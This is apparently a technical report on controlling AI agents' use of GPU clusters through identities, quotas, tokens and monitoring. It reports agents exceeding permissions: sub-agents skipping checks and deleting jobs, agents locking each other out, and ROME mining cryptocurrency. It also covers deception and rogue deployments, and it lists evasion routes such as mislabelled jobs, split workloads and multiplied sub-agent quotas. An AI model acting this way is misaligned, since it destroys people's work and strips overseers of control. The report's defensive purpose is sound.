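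The recordings need protection too. If training runs while the site is making them, the detector can later miss hidden training without raising false alarms that would reveal the problem. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and regularly testing the detector with known training. The training used in the test should closely resemble the declared work, because a weakened detector may still recognize obvious training.

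Power use is also a poor measure of how much hidden work ran. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates that, for A100 GPUs in the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the tightest restrictions considered, which included re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. For a job using 8 such GPUs for 24 hours, that would be equivalent to about 11 GPU-hours.

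Re-running part of a job is therefore a promising check. A site could restart the fine-tuning job from a saved checkpoint and repeat 15 minutes of it. This would use 2 GPU-hours, about 1% of the original job's total. If the declared script and data produced the later checkpoints, the new results should be close to the old ones.

Two runs of the same job may produce different results even without tampering. Metere notes that parallel programs can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits, and in some simulations the differences grow. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove tampering. Comparing the results would also fail to detect a corrupted dataset, because both runs would read the same data.

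### Jobs that pass and still defeat the policy

An agent can evade a rule that relies on a declared property, such as a job's purpose, by declaring it falsely. For example, it could label a training job as evaluation to avoid a review. Operators can defend against this by basing permissions on enforced or attested properties, using a template where the purpose matters, and investigating jobs whose measurements contradict their labels.

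Work split into jobs that each fall below a threshold can also pass the check. A cumulative budget narrows this gap only if the site can tell that the jobs belong to the same person or agent.

The content of some jobs can still change after they pass the check. The script, the image behind a tag or the dataset may change while the job waits in the queue, and a program can download more code after it starts. Digests, read-only copies and a hash check at launch help guard against changes to files that exist before the job starts. Blocking network access during the run, or allowing only an approved package mirror, limits what the program can download.

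An admitted job can also take on new work. Interactive notebooks and worker pools are designed to hold GPUs and run whatever tasks users send them. Wang and colleagues submitted the 241 jobs in one test as tasks within Ray, a system for distributing work that can run on an existing cluster without changes to the cluster's scheduler. That scheduler may record one large job and none of the tasks inside it. The best defence is to check each task at the worker pool, under the same rules as separate jobs. If the pool cannot do that, the site can give it a short time limit and monitor the programs it starts.

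## Whose identity and quota an agent's job uses

A verified credential shows whose login was used to submit a job, but not whether that person or an agent used it. If the agent submits the fine-tuning job from the researcher's session, Slurm records the researcher as the owner, charges the lab's account and lets the job read the researcher's files. Sites disagree about whether this is acceptable.

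When an agent uses its user's identity, one person is responsible for everything done under the account, nobody has to create or retire extra accounts, and the agent can open the files it needs. This works well for a researcher who runs one agent and watches it. But an administrator cannot lower the agent's quota or revoke its access without doing the same to the researcher, and cannot list the agent's jobs separately from the researcher's.

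A site can limit, audit and revoke an agent separately if the agent has its own identity. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, argues that an agent needs a separate account, minimal permissions and its own audit trail. The user can still be fully responsible for the agent, because the site can register a named owner for each one.

Separate identities create upkeep. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that Arrakis Security, a vendor, examined thousands of its customers' agents and found that 76% of the enabled ones had not run in 60 days. These dormant agents still had working access, and outsiders could start about a quarter of them through an unsigned web request. Some agents run only once a quarter, so 76% overstates how many were abandoned, but 44% had not run in 180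 days. A cluster could avoid most of this lingering access by giving every agent identity an expiry date as well as an owner.

The agent must also be unable to use the researcher's identity. If it runs in the researcher's shell, it can submit jobs under the researcher's name and avoid any limit placed only on its own. It therefore has to run under a different system user, or on a machine that holds none of the researcher's keys.

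### Grants, approvals and delegated tokens

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a review published in November 2026, separates four terms that are easy to confuse. In the running example, they would apply as follows:

- **Authority** is everything a person or agent may reach and do. The researcher's authority includes the lab's whole GPU quota.
- A **permission** is one allowed operation, such as creating jobs in the lab's project.
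- A **grant** delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, such as one fine-tuning run on 8 GPUs for 24 hours.
- An **approval** is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation, or of an extension to the grant.

An agent that uses a researcher's login gets the researcher's full authority, even if the researcher meant to authorize only one run. The review also notes that tasks sharing a model can have different identities and grants. A single cluster account for "Claude Code" would therefore be of little use, since it would combine the work of every researcher who runs that program.

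In the token exchange standard for OAuth, a widely used system for delegating access, a delegated token can identify the researcher as its subject and the agent acting for them in a second field. If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent becomes the current actor and the first agent moves to a nested field. Under the standard, nested actors are for information only, so a service decides whether to allow a request based on the researcher and the sub-agent. Any limit on the first agent has to be written into the sub-agent's token too.

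Several designs in the *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* survey make this narrowing automatic. One of them, CAPMAS, uses macaroons, which are tokens that a holder can restrict further but cannot loosen. An agent with a grant for 8 GPUs could give a sub-agent a token for 2, and the sub-agent could not raise the limit back to 8. Choosing the right scope at the start is harder. CAPMAS and one other design match permissions to the meaning of the task, and the survey warns that this choice may depend on a model. If the model chooses the wrong scope, the cryptography still enforces it.

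Other designs keep the credential away from the agent. In SUDP, the user approves a standard description of one operation, and a custodian program that holds the credentials carries out only the operation that matches it. On a cluster, the custodian could hold the Slurm token and submit the approved fine-tuning job, so a hijacked agent would have no token to steal.

Revocation is more complicated when several people share an agent. VERA, also in the review, tracks delegations as a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent path of authorization remains valid. If two researchers both use a data-preparation agent and one withdraws authorization, the agent keeps working for the other. Stopping a hijacked agent therefore requires revoking every path.

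### Service accounts in Kubernetes

Kubernetes has a kind of identity meant for software, the service account, which belongs to a namespace. A role lists the operations an identity may perform, and a role binding assigns the role to it. The fine-tuning agent could have a role with this rule:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: ["batch"]
  resources: ["jobs"]
  verbs: ["create", "get", "list", "watch"]
```

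The agent could submit jobs and follow their progress, but not edit or delete them. Role rules only add permissions, so a narrow role does not limit the agent if another binding grants it more.

Kubernetes can issue service account tokens that expire after a set time, usually an hour. A copied token therefore soon stops working, unlike the non-expiring keys that Arrakis found in the configurations of 19% of agents. Deleting the service account invalidates its tokens immediately. Neither expiry nor deletion stops a job that Kubernetes has already accepted.

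A site that prefers delegated tokens can configure Kubernetes to accept them from an outside login service, map the researcher to the username, and copy the agent's name into an extra field. Admission policies can read that field, but the built-in role rules don't use it, so the agent would have the researcher's permissions except where an admission policy restricted them.

### Users, accounts and tokens in Slurm

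Slurm identifies the owner of a job by a system user ID, so an agent needs its own system user to have its own identity. The site can then create an association for that user, with its own limits and usage record. In an emergency, an administrator could set the agent's limit on submitted jobs to zero and cancel its existing jobs, while leaving the researcher's jobs running.

Running the agent as a separate user has practical drawbacks. The agent cannot read the researcher's private files, so the lab has to put the base model and dataset in a shared directory. The researcher also cannot cancel the agent's jobs, because Slurm treats them as another user's. One solution is to put the lab's agents in a sub-account and make the researcher its coordinator, a role that can cancel jobs in that account.

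Slurm can also issue signed tokens, mainly for programs that use its web API. They last 30 minutes by default and contain a single username, with no field for an agent acting on that person's behalf. Ordinary users can create their own tokens and choose how long they last. An agent running as the researcher could therefore obtain a token that stays valid after its session ends, unless the site sets a maximum lifetime or reserves token creation for administrators.

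### Where an identity disappears

Even a site that gives each agent its own identity can lose track of it when a request passes from one system to another. Suppose an agent uses its own service account to create a Kubernetes Job on a cluster with Slurm-bridge. With the default settings, the records would show:

| Record | Identity shown |
|---|---|
| Kubernetes log, creation of the Job | The agent's service account |
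| Kubernetes log, creation of the pod | The controller that created it |
| Slurm's job records | SlurmUser, Slurm's administrative account |
| Process on the node | The user ID set in the pod or its image |

Anyone who looked only in Slurm would find the work of every agent and every researcher under one name.

The Kyverno policy that SchedMD recommends stops an agent from naming another Slurm user in a pod's annotation. The published example covers only the `alice-hpc` namespace. A site has to extend it to every namespace from which the bridge accepts work, or agents in uncovered namespaces could still name any user.

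The policy gets its data from a script, for which SchedMD says usernames should match in Slurm, Kubernetes and the site's login system. The script's listed tasks are to fetch users, create their namespaces, record their Slurm details and give them permissions. None of these tasks removes access, so the site should add a step that does so when an agent's registration ends. If the script runs hourly, the agent could keep its access for up to an hour after that.

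The bridge submits all its placeholder jobs with one token, generated at installation. That token can submit work in other users' names, so no agent should be able to create pods in the namespace where it is stored.

A site can test the whole arrangement by submitting a small job as an agent and looking it up in each system. If any record shows a shared account, the site needs a reliable way to match that record to the agent, such as a job ID that appears in both logs.

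An agent can also get work done under another agent's identity without taking its credentials. Help Net Security describes agents that pass tasks to other agents, which run them with their own permissions and return the output. An agent limited to 8 GPUs could ask a cluster assistant with a limit of 64 to run a larger job. The assistant should therefore submit the job under the requester's grant and charge it to the requester's budget.

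### Ten sub-agents with 8 GPUs each

Giving agents separate identities can multiply their quota. Suppose the fine-tuning agent starts ten sub-agents to try different settings, each with its own identity and a limit of 8 GPUs. Together they can hold 80 GPUs without any of them exceeding its limit. That is 1,920 GPU-hours a day, enough to complete Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week project in 30 hours.

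Narrower tokens would not prevent this, because each restricts one sub-agent and none restricts the sum. The sub-agents need a shared parent limit. In Slurm, an administrator could set one up like this:

```
sacctmgr add account lab-a-agents parent=lab-a GrpTRES=gres/gpu=12
sacctmgr add user agent-01 account=lab-a-agents GrpTRES=gres/gpu=8
```

The second command would be repeated for each sub-agent. Any one of them could then hold up to 8 GPUs, but all ten together could hold only 12 and so use at most 288 GPU-hours a day. The lab's own limit still applies in addition to these two limits.

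Some limits on an account apply to each user separately, while others apply to all its users combined. With `MaxJobs=4` on the agents' account, each of the ten sub-agents could run 4 jobs at once, for a total of 40, whereas `GrpJobs=4` would limit them to 4 in total.

A Kubernetes ResourceQuota covers one namespace, so ten sub-agents in separate namespaces with quotas of 8 GPUs each can use 80 GPUs in total. The site could put all the sub-agents in one namespace, but that makes it harder to keep their files and secrets apart. With Kueue, the sub-agents can keep separate namespaces and send their jobs to one ClusterQueue with a quota of 12 GPUs and no borrowing.

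In either system, an agent that can create identities or projects controls how many quotas exist. The NVIDIA agent that created a project and set its quota had this power. Such an agent should be able to create child identities or projects only under an existing parent limit.

A budget shared through tokens has a similar weakness. If a grant allows 200 GPU-hours and the agent copies it to ten sub-agents, they could use 2,000 unless one ledger records all their use. The ledger also has to handle requests one at a time. If 12 GPUs are free and two sub-agents each request 8 at the same moment, both requests could be admitted, for a total of 16. Bounded Agents, another design in the November review, tracks budgets and session history, but its guarantee for combined actions assumes that admission decisions happen one at a time.

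Parent limits also guard against unplanned cooperation between agents. According to Help Net Security, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during an OpenAI evaluation had set up an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents that can communicate like this can also split a large workload across their separate quotas.

### Jobs that submit further jobs

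Research workflows often submit jobs from inside other jobs. For example, a fine-tuning script might finish by submitting an evaluation job. The new job normally runs under the same identity as the job that submitted it, even if the agent that wrote the script stopped hours earlier.

A mistake in such a script can keep jobs running indefinitely. If the fine-tuning job resubmitted itself at the end of each run, it would use 192 GPU-hours a day until somebody noticed. If each job submitted two more, the tenth generation after the first would contain 1,024 jobs. A cap on the number of GPUs held at once would slow this down but not stop it.

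Short-lived tokens do not solve this problem in Slurm, because on a typical cluster a program inside a job can run `sbatch` without any stored token. The program runs under the job owner's user ID, which the node's credential service authenticates. A site can block these submissions by leaving the compute nodes out of `AllocNodes`, the setting that lists the machines from which a partition accepts jobs. This also breaks legitimate workflows that submit jobs from inside other jobs, so a better compromise may be to allow such submissions only to a partition with a small cumulative budget.

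By default, a Kubernetes pod receives a token for its service account, and Kubernetes renews the token for as long as the pod runs. An agent's job should therefore use a different service account from the agent's own, one that cannot create jobs. Anyone who can create a pod or Job can choose any service account in the namespace, including a more powerful one, so an admission rule should restrict which accounts an agent's jobs may use.

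If a workflow needs to create jobs, those child jobs should draw on the same grant as the original job. An approval for 192 GPU-hours would then cover the fine-tuning run and any jobs it starts.

### The jobs an agent deleted at Anthropic

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging or automatically monitoring this employee's AI use. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. The sub-agents were also unmonitored, and one deleted a large number of jobs.

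Anthropic noticed the agents because of the deletion. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because it has no record of what the agent was doing. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), another reader's analysis, also attributes the uncertainty about intent to the missing logs.

Anthropic has since added controls that it says would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping permission checks. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive clusters, according to a passage quoted by thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

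If the probable explanation is right, most of the damage would have been prevented if each sub-agent had its own identity and could delete only the jobs it had submitted. The agent's mistaken attempts to delete other jobs would have been refused. Separate identities would also have shown which sub-agent sent each command, but not why, so a site that wants to tell an error from sabotage has to keep the agents' own logs as well. The program that starts an agent should begin the log, since an agent running with its checks turned off cannot be relied on to do it.

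### Agents that stopped each other's work

In a separate Anthropic experiment, agents with conflicting instructions shared a computer system. Many runs ended with one agent taking away another's access, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*. The methods included locking accounts, blocking remote logins and removing administrator rights. Another excerpt, on the link site skybrian, describes scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

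Other agents gave up, and some recognized that the conflict came from their instructions. These agents agreed to a truce, cleaned up their code and asked for a person to intervene. More capable models were not consistently better at this. Anthropic's Mythos-class models often locked the others out first and resolved the conflict afterwards.

Because the experimenters created the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents on a real cluster would attack each other. But a busy cluster can produce milder conflicts without anyone intending them. For example, when two agents are waiting for the same 8 GPUs, each has a reason to cancel the other's job.

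Ordinary system permissions can block most of these methods. Linux normally lets a program kill only processes with the same user ID, so agents that share the researcher's login can kill one another's work. Giving each agent a separate user prevents this, unless the agents have administrator rights. Locking another account also normally requires those rights, which an agent that only runs jobs doesn't need. The disguised code is a reason to identify agents by their credentials rather than by names in files or job labels.

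### Permission to cancel

Cancelling jobs can waste more GPU time than a bad submission, since one command can end many jobs that have run for hours without a checkpoint. Sites tend to think of submission as the dangerous permission because it uses up GPUs, while cancellation frees them.

A database deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, shows how a careless permission can lead to this kind of loss. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a credential problem. Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* explains that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Somebody had created the token to manage website domains, but the hosting provider, Railway, gave every token full permissions. The agent used it to delete a storage volume containing the company's live database and its backups, which took nine seconds.

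ITPro reports that Railway recovered the data and changed its API so that deletions can be undone for 48 hours, as its dashboard already allowed. A cluster cannot offer the same protection for a running job, because the contents of the GPUs' memory are lost when the job ends. It can delay the cancellation instead. Waiting ten minutes before ending an 8-GPU job uses about 1.3 GPU-hours and gives the owner time to object. The site can put a queued job on hold, which is easy to reverse.

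An agent should usually be allowed to cancel the jobs it submitted and no others. If the fine-tuning run is clearly failing after an hour, an agent that can cancel it saves the remaining 23 hours on 8 GPUs, or 184 GPU-hours.

Giving each agent a separate Slurm user is enough to enforce this, as long as no agent is an account coordinator or administrator. If agents share a user with each other or with the researcher, Slurm cannot distinguish their jobs. The submit plugin does not help, because its two functions run only when someone submits or changes a job. A tool server could enforce it by keeping a list of the job IDs each agent has started and accepting cancellations only for those, but only if the agent cannot run `scancel` any other way.

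Kubernetes treats `create` and `delete` as separate permissions, but a role cannot limit deletion to an agent's own jobs, so an agent that can delete Jobs in a namespace can normally delete all of them. To prevent this, the site can give each agent its own namespace or use two admission rules. The first writes the submitter's username on each new Job and prevents later changes to that username. The second rejects an agent's request to delete a Job unless the agent's username matches the one on the Job. A separate permission, `deletecollection`, covers deleting many objects at once, and agents rarely need it.

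Some edits have the same effect as cancellation. Suspending a running Kubernetes Job deletes its pods, and shortening a Slurm job's time limit can end it early. The example policies for Kubernetes and Slurm block both edits by agents, but a site that relaxes those policies should treat the edits as cancellations.

A site could let an agent cancel five of its own jobs an hour and require a person's approval for more, which would help catch a faulty cleanup script before it cancels many jobs. A webhook or tool server would have to keep the count, since Kubernetes' built-in policies check one request at a time.

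Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. It concludes that the engineering task is to cap the damage an agent can do. On a GPU cluster, that cap should cover both the GPU-hours an agent can use and the GPU-hours of work it can destroy in running jobs.

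## Whether all GPU work passes through admission control

Admission control covers only work submitted to it. If an agent starts `finetune.py` in a notebook that already holds 8 GPUs, neither Kubernetes nor Slurm receives a new request, so a rule about jobs over 100 GPU-hours does not apply to that run.

Most clusters have several routes of this kind, and each has a standard defence:

| Where GPU work can run | Why admission control misses it | Standard defence |
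|---|---|---|
| Long allocations and notebooks | The site admitted the session, not each program in it | Time limits and automatic cancellation of idle sessions |
| Model servers | One admitted server answers many clients | A login and a usage limit for each client |
| Training environments | The training system already holds its GPUs | Sandboxes without GPUs and with restricted network access |
| Direct logins to nodes | A program started this way is not a job | Logins tied to a running job, plus device isolation |
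| Exempted system namespaces | Rules skip them so that the cluster can recover from faults | Tight write access, with default queue management elsewhere |
| Separate cloud accounts | The cloud provider starts the machine | Central control of accounts and spending |

### Notebooks and model servers

Researchers like long allocations because they can try things without queueing each time, but whatever program starts next can use any time they leave unused. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, measured a university cluster with 319 GPUs over ten days in autumn 2024. Jobs that never used their GPUs took up 2.82% of all reserved GPU time, and most of that time came from jobs longer than eight hours.

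Princeton University's tool *Job Defense Shield* finds such jobs. It can warn users about excessive time limits and cancel jobs whose GPUs sit at 0% use. In one Princeton example, it warns the user after about one hour and cancels the job after two. An 8-GPU notebook that a researcher forgot on Friday evening would then waste 16 GPU-hours, instead of about 500 if it ran until Monday morning. The tool would not cancel a notebook that an agent kept busy with unapproved work, so a site also needs a limit on how long any session can last.

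A model server can run for months after a single admission decision. Kubernetes usually runs one as a Deployment or StatefulSet, so a policy that covers only Jobs does not apply to it. These servers are hard to find afterwards. Balamurugan and Bush examined 500,000 Slurm jobs and could identify only 903 that resembled vLLM, a common program for serving models. They did not search the job scripts, which would have raised privacy concerns.

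A site should therefore register each server when admitting it and require every client to log in. An agent that can send unlimited requests to an existing server can do a great deal of work without launching its own GPU job. The API key that an attacker took from METR's dashboard had no spending limit, which is partly why the theft went on for three weeks.

### Logins to GPU nodes

Many Slurm clusters let users log in to a compute node to check on their jobs. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes a module that blocks these logins unless the user has a job running on that node. The module adds each allowed login session to the user's job. Slurm then counts the session's processes as part of the job and ends them when the job ends.

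This module and device isolation depend on each other. Suppose the researcher has a one-GPU job on an eight-GPU node. Without device isolation, a program in the job could use the other seven GPUs. If the site had isolation but not the module, a program in a separate login session could still use them, because the session would be outside the job's limits. SchedMD's *cgroup.conf* therefore advises sites to set up both.

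The module always admits the root user, and a site can configure its login rules to let other administrators bypass it too. If a user has several jobs on the node and the module cannot determine which one the login came from, it picks the newest by default, so the use may count towards the wrong job. SchedMD warns that multi-factor authentication may stop the module from attaching sessions to jobs. A site should test the module with an ordinary account after any change to its login system, and should not give root access to an agent that only runs jobs.

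### Workloads outside the queue

Kueue applies its quotas only to the workloads it manages. A site can bring the rest under its control in three main ways:

- **Assign a default queue.** If a namespace has a LocalQueue called `default`, Kueue puts jobs that name no queue into it. Kueue's *Setup default LocalQueue* notes that this does not affect other namespaces.
- **Suspend work that names no queue.** With the setting in Kueue's *Setup manageJobsWithoutQueueName*, such work waits until someone adds a queue label. By default, the setting covers every namespace except `kube-system` and `kueue-system`.
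- **Reject jobs that name no queue.** Kueue's *Setup a Job Admission Policy* gives a policy that does this in namespaces an administrator has labelled as managed. In its example, Kueue neither manages nor rejects jobs in unlabelled namespaces.

Suspending the work is probably the safest choice for agents, because it covers a new namespace immediately. With the other two, someone has to set up each namespace, so an agent with permission to create projects could work in one that nobody had set up. The same problem arises if the site lists the managed namespaces by name, an option in Kueue's *Opt-in Namespace Management*.

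Kueue can also undercount work it manages. It calculates quota use from the resources a workload requests, so a workload that requests nothing uses no quota. Kueue offers a second policy that rejects Jobs, Deployments and StatefulSets unless every container requests something. A CPU request alone satisfies this policy, so the policy doesn't guarantee that Kueue counts the GPUs. Workloads can also change after admission. Kueue 0.19.1 fixed a flaw that let one type of multi-node workload grow beyond its reserved quota.

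Undercounting GPUs normally does no harm, because a container that requests no GPUs gets none. The exceptions are management containers, such as monitoring agents, which can reach every GPU on a node without an allocation. NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support* recommends that only these containers use management access. NVIDIA's GPU Operator sets up GPUs on Kubernetes nodes. According to its *Release Notes*, version 26.7.0 began restricting management access at sites that use its NRI plugin, so that by default only pods in the operator's own namespace can request it. Other sites need an admission rule that does the same.

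### Exempted namespaces and static pods

Sites exempt system namespaces so that a faulty webhook cannot stop the cluster from recovering. AWS's *Admission Webhook Protection* recommends that all production clusters on its EKS Anywhere service let certain critical operations skip custom webhooks.

The exemption makes write access to those namespaces more valuable, and an agent that submits training jobs doesn't need that access. Because a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy needs no separate service, a site could also use one to narrow the exemption by refusing only GPU requests in `kube-system`.

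Static pods are a related exception. A node starts them from its own files, and the API server receives only a mirror copy. Changing the copy doesn't change the pod. The Kubernetes project suggests allowing static pods only in specific namespaces, but the more basic defence is to control who can write to the node's configuration files.

### Separate cloud accounts

If the cluster is full, an agent with a cloud login could rent a machine with 8 GPUs for a day. That is 192 GPU-hours, the same as the job in the running example, but the lab's scheduler would not record them or apply its quota or policy code to them.

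The usual defence is to create every cloud account under one parent organization. Central administrators can then forbid GPU machines in most accounts, cap them in the rest and receive a single bill. They can also require a tag that links each machine to an approved request, which gives cloud work a record similar to a job ID. Spending alerts are a useful backup, but a cap is better at preventing a large loss because charges often appear hours after the use.

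Central control does not cover an account that a researcher opens with a personal card. The site can still make such an account less useful by keeping sensitive data and cloud credentials out of the agent's reach. Zhu and Wang's broker, which withholds a new machine until it has checked what the machine can do, would also help if the agent has no other way to rent machines.

### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

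*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent misused GPUs without submitting a job. This happened during the development of ROME, an open-source agent model trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

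The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had mined cryptocurrency on GPU capacity already provisioned for the project. In another instance, it had opened a connection to an outside address that could have allowed remote access past the filters on incoming traffic. Neither action was requested in any prompt or needed for the tasks.

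A check at job submission would not have caught the mining program, because the program did not start a new job. The training system already held the GPUs and had its own software for dividing them up. One component moves GPUs between running the agent on practice tasks and updating the model. Another manages the sandboxes for those tasks and can run tens of thousands at once. A cluster scheduler could record all of this as one long job, and the mining program would be one more process within it. The sandbox manager also performs admission control, but a check made when a sandbox is created cannot cover programs that the agent decides to run later.

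Network limits would have been more useful. Mining is profitable only if the program can reach the internet, so a rule that allowed connections only to the addresses needed for training would have made it unprofitable. *Let It Flow* describes a sandbox system that supports such rules for each sandbox. Many coding tasks need no GPU, so a site can also run their sandboxes on machines without one.

The team responded by creating training examples in which the agent encounters a hidden security risk and acts safely. This may make the behaviour less common, but it does not restrict what the agent can reach. The firewall also provides only partial protection, because it detected the mining from its network traffic. An agent that used the same GPUs to train a model and saved the result locally might not have set off an alert.

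### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

An agent that keeps running in secret is a bigger problem than one that diverts GPUs for a few hours. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models.

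METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR also found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could fail.

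The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. ROME's mining is hard to assign to either category, because its tasks did not call for mining and the paper describes it as a side effect of training.

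The assessment had unusually good access but depended on the cooperation of the companies, which could withdraw without public notice and redact their own information. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. The assessment is also becoming dated, because the period it covered ended in March and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

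METR's distinction between small and robust deployments helps show what admission control can do. A small deployment might fit into the spare capacity of an admitted job or send its requests to a model server already running. A large one needs many GPUs for a long time, so it would have to submit jobs, which the rules can limit, or take GPUs that other people are waiting for, which makes it easier to notice.

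### Comparing GPU use with admitted jobs

To look for work that bypassed admission control, a site can compare how much its GPUs were used with how much use it approved. The simplest version of this method, called reconciliation, subtracts the GPU-hours of admitted jobs from the measured busy GPU-hours.

Suppose that over one day, hardware counters on a 1,000-GPU cluster record 21,600 busy GPU-hours, while the scheduler's records show that admitted jobs held 21,400. The gap of 200 GPU-hours, or about eight GPUs for a day, is roughly the size of the fine-tuning job, and it would be worth finding out where the use took place. If it was on eight GPUs in one node, someone probably ran a job outside the scheduler, whereas 12 minutes on each of the 1,000 GPUs would more likely be a maintenance test.

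The actual amount of outside work may be much larger than the gap, because admitted jobs do not keep their GPUs busy all the time. If *O* is the busy time outside admitted jobs and *U* is the time that admitted jobs left their GPUs unused, then:

gap = *O* − *U*

At the rate that Sheinberg and colleagues measured, completely idle jobs alone would account for about 600 of the 21,400 admitted GPU-hours. A gap of 200 would then require at least 800 GPU-hours of outside work. A cluster could have a negative gap while hundreds of GPU-hours went to unapproved work. If the measurements are accurate, a positive gap is therefore good evidence of outside use, but a zero gap is not evidence that there was none.

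Matching each GPU separately avoids this problem. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) did this on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at NERSC, in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*. Perlmutter's monitoring system reads each GPU's counters every 10 seconds and records the node, the GPU and the time, but not the job. They assigned each reading to the Slurm job running on that node at that time. They discarded readings that matched no job because they were studying jobs, but a site looking for unapproved work would examine those readings first.

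It would also have to keep some of the jobs that Cankur and colleagues removed, such as those from staff accounts and those shorter than three minutes, or their legitimate GPU use would look like work run outside the scheduler. The monitor has to run on every node at all times, including when the scheduler lists the node as empty. On Kubernetes, the matching can be more direct because, according to NVIDIA, version 26.3.2 of the GPU Operator can attach a pod's ID to its GPU measurements.

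The site also has to decide what counts as busy. The usual measure counts a GPU as in use whenever any program is running on it. Sheinberg and colleagues note that an A100 can show 100% when only one of its 108 processing units is working. This sensitivity helps the site find activity on a GPU that should be empty, because even a small program registers.

### Misuse that leaves no gap

Reconciliation cannot detect misuse inside an admitted job. If a hijacked agent uses its approved 192 GPU-hours to train an attacker's model, both totals still include those 192 GPU-hours. ROME's mining would also have left no gap between the totals if the site had counted the training system's GPUs as admitted.

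A GPU job often leaves enough capacity for a second program to run alongside it. Half of the jobs that Sheinberg and colleagues studied used less than 5% of the GPU's processing units on average. The usual measure of GPU use might read 100% both before and after the second program starts. Their finer measure would show the increase, and collecting it ten times a second took about 0.9% of one CPU core on a four-GPU node. But an increase doesn't prove misuse, because many legitimate jobs alternate between light and heavy work.

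Some allocations also include GPUs that nobody requested. On Perlmutter, Slurm gives a job all four GPUs on a node even if the user asks for one, so Cankur and colleagues found no jobs with fewer than four. If the site counts all four as admitted, work on the other three does not bypass admission control. If it counts only the one requested, a program that innocently uses the whole node looks like a violation. In either case, detecting misuse requires monitoring inside the job, such as the behaviour profiles in AEGIS.

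Reconciliation also covers only the GPUs that the site measures, so it misses rented cloud machines. To find those, the site needs the provider's bill. A person with administrator rights could disable the monitor on a node, but power readings or network logs collected outside the node are harder to tamper with.

### The value of a gate with gaps

Admission control is still useful when some work can avoid it. Agents that make honest mistakes usually submit jobs through the scheduler, where the check catches those mistakes. An agent that deliberately avoids the scheduler loses the easiest source of GPUs and has to find spare capacity elsewhere, which limits the scale of what it can do. Operators also need the list of admitted jobs to tell quickly whether busy GPUs are supposed to be in use.

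Relying on admission control can create unfounded confidence, because a report that every submitted job complied with policy is easily mistaken for a report that all GPU work did. ROME's developers had a sandbox, but *Let It Flow* says the agent's behaviour violated the "assumed execution boundary". The developers learned of this only because their cloud provider was monitoring the network. A site that spent its whole security budget on submission rules might have had no such alert.

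This objection applies more to how sites describe their controls than to the controls themselves, because removing admission control would leave the other routes to the GPUs open and add another. A site can reduce false confidence in its controls by publishing the share of busy GPU time it matched to admitted jobs and listing the machines and accounts that figure excludes.

The site can also test each route. Staff could run a harmless program on one GPU through a direct login, an old notebook and a cloud account, without telling the people who watch for unapproved use. If nobody notices the notebook program within a week, the monitoring does not cover notebooks.
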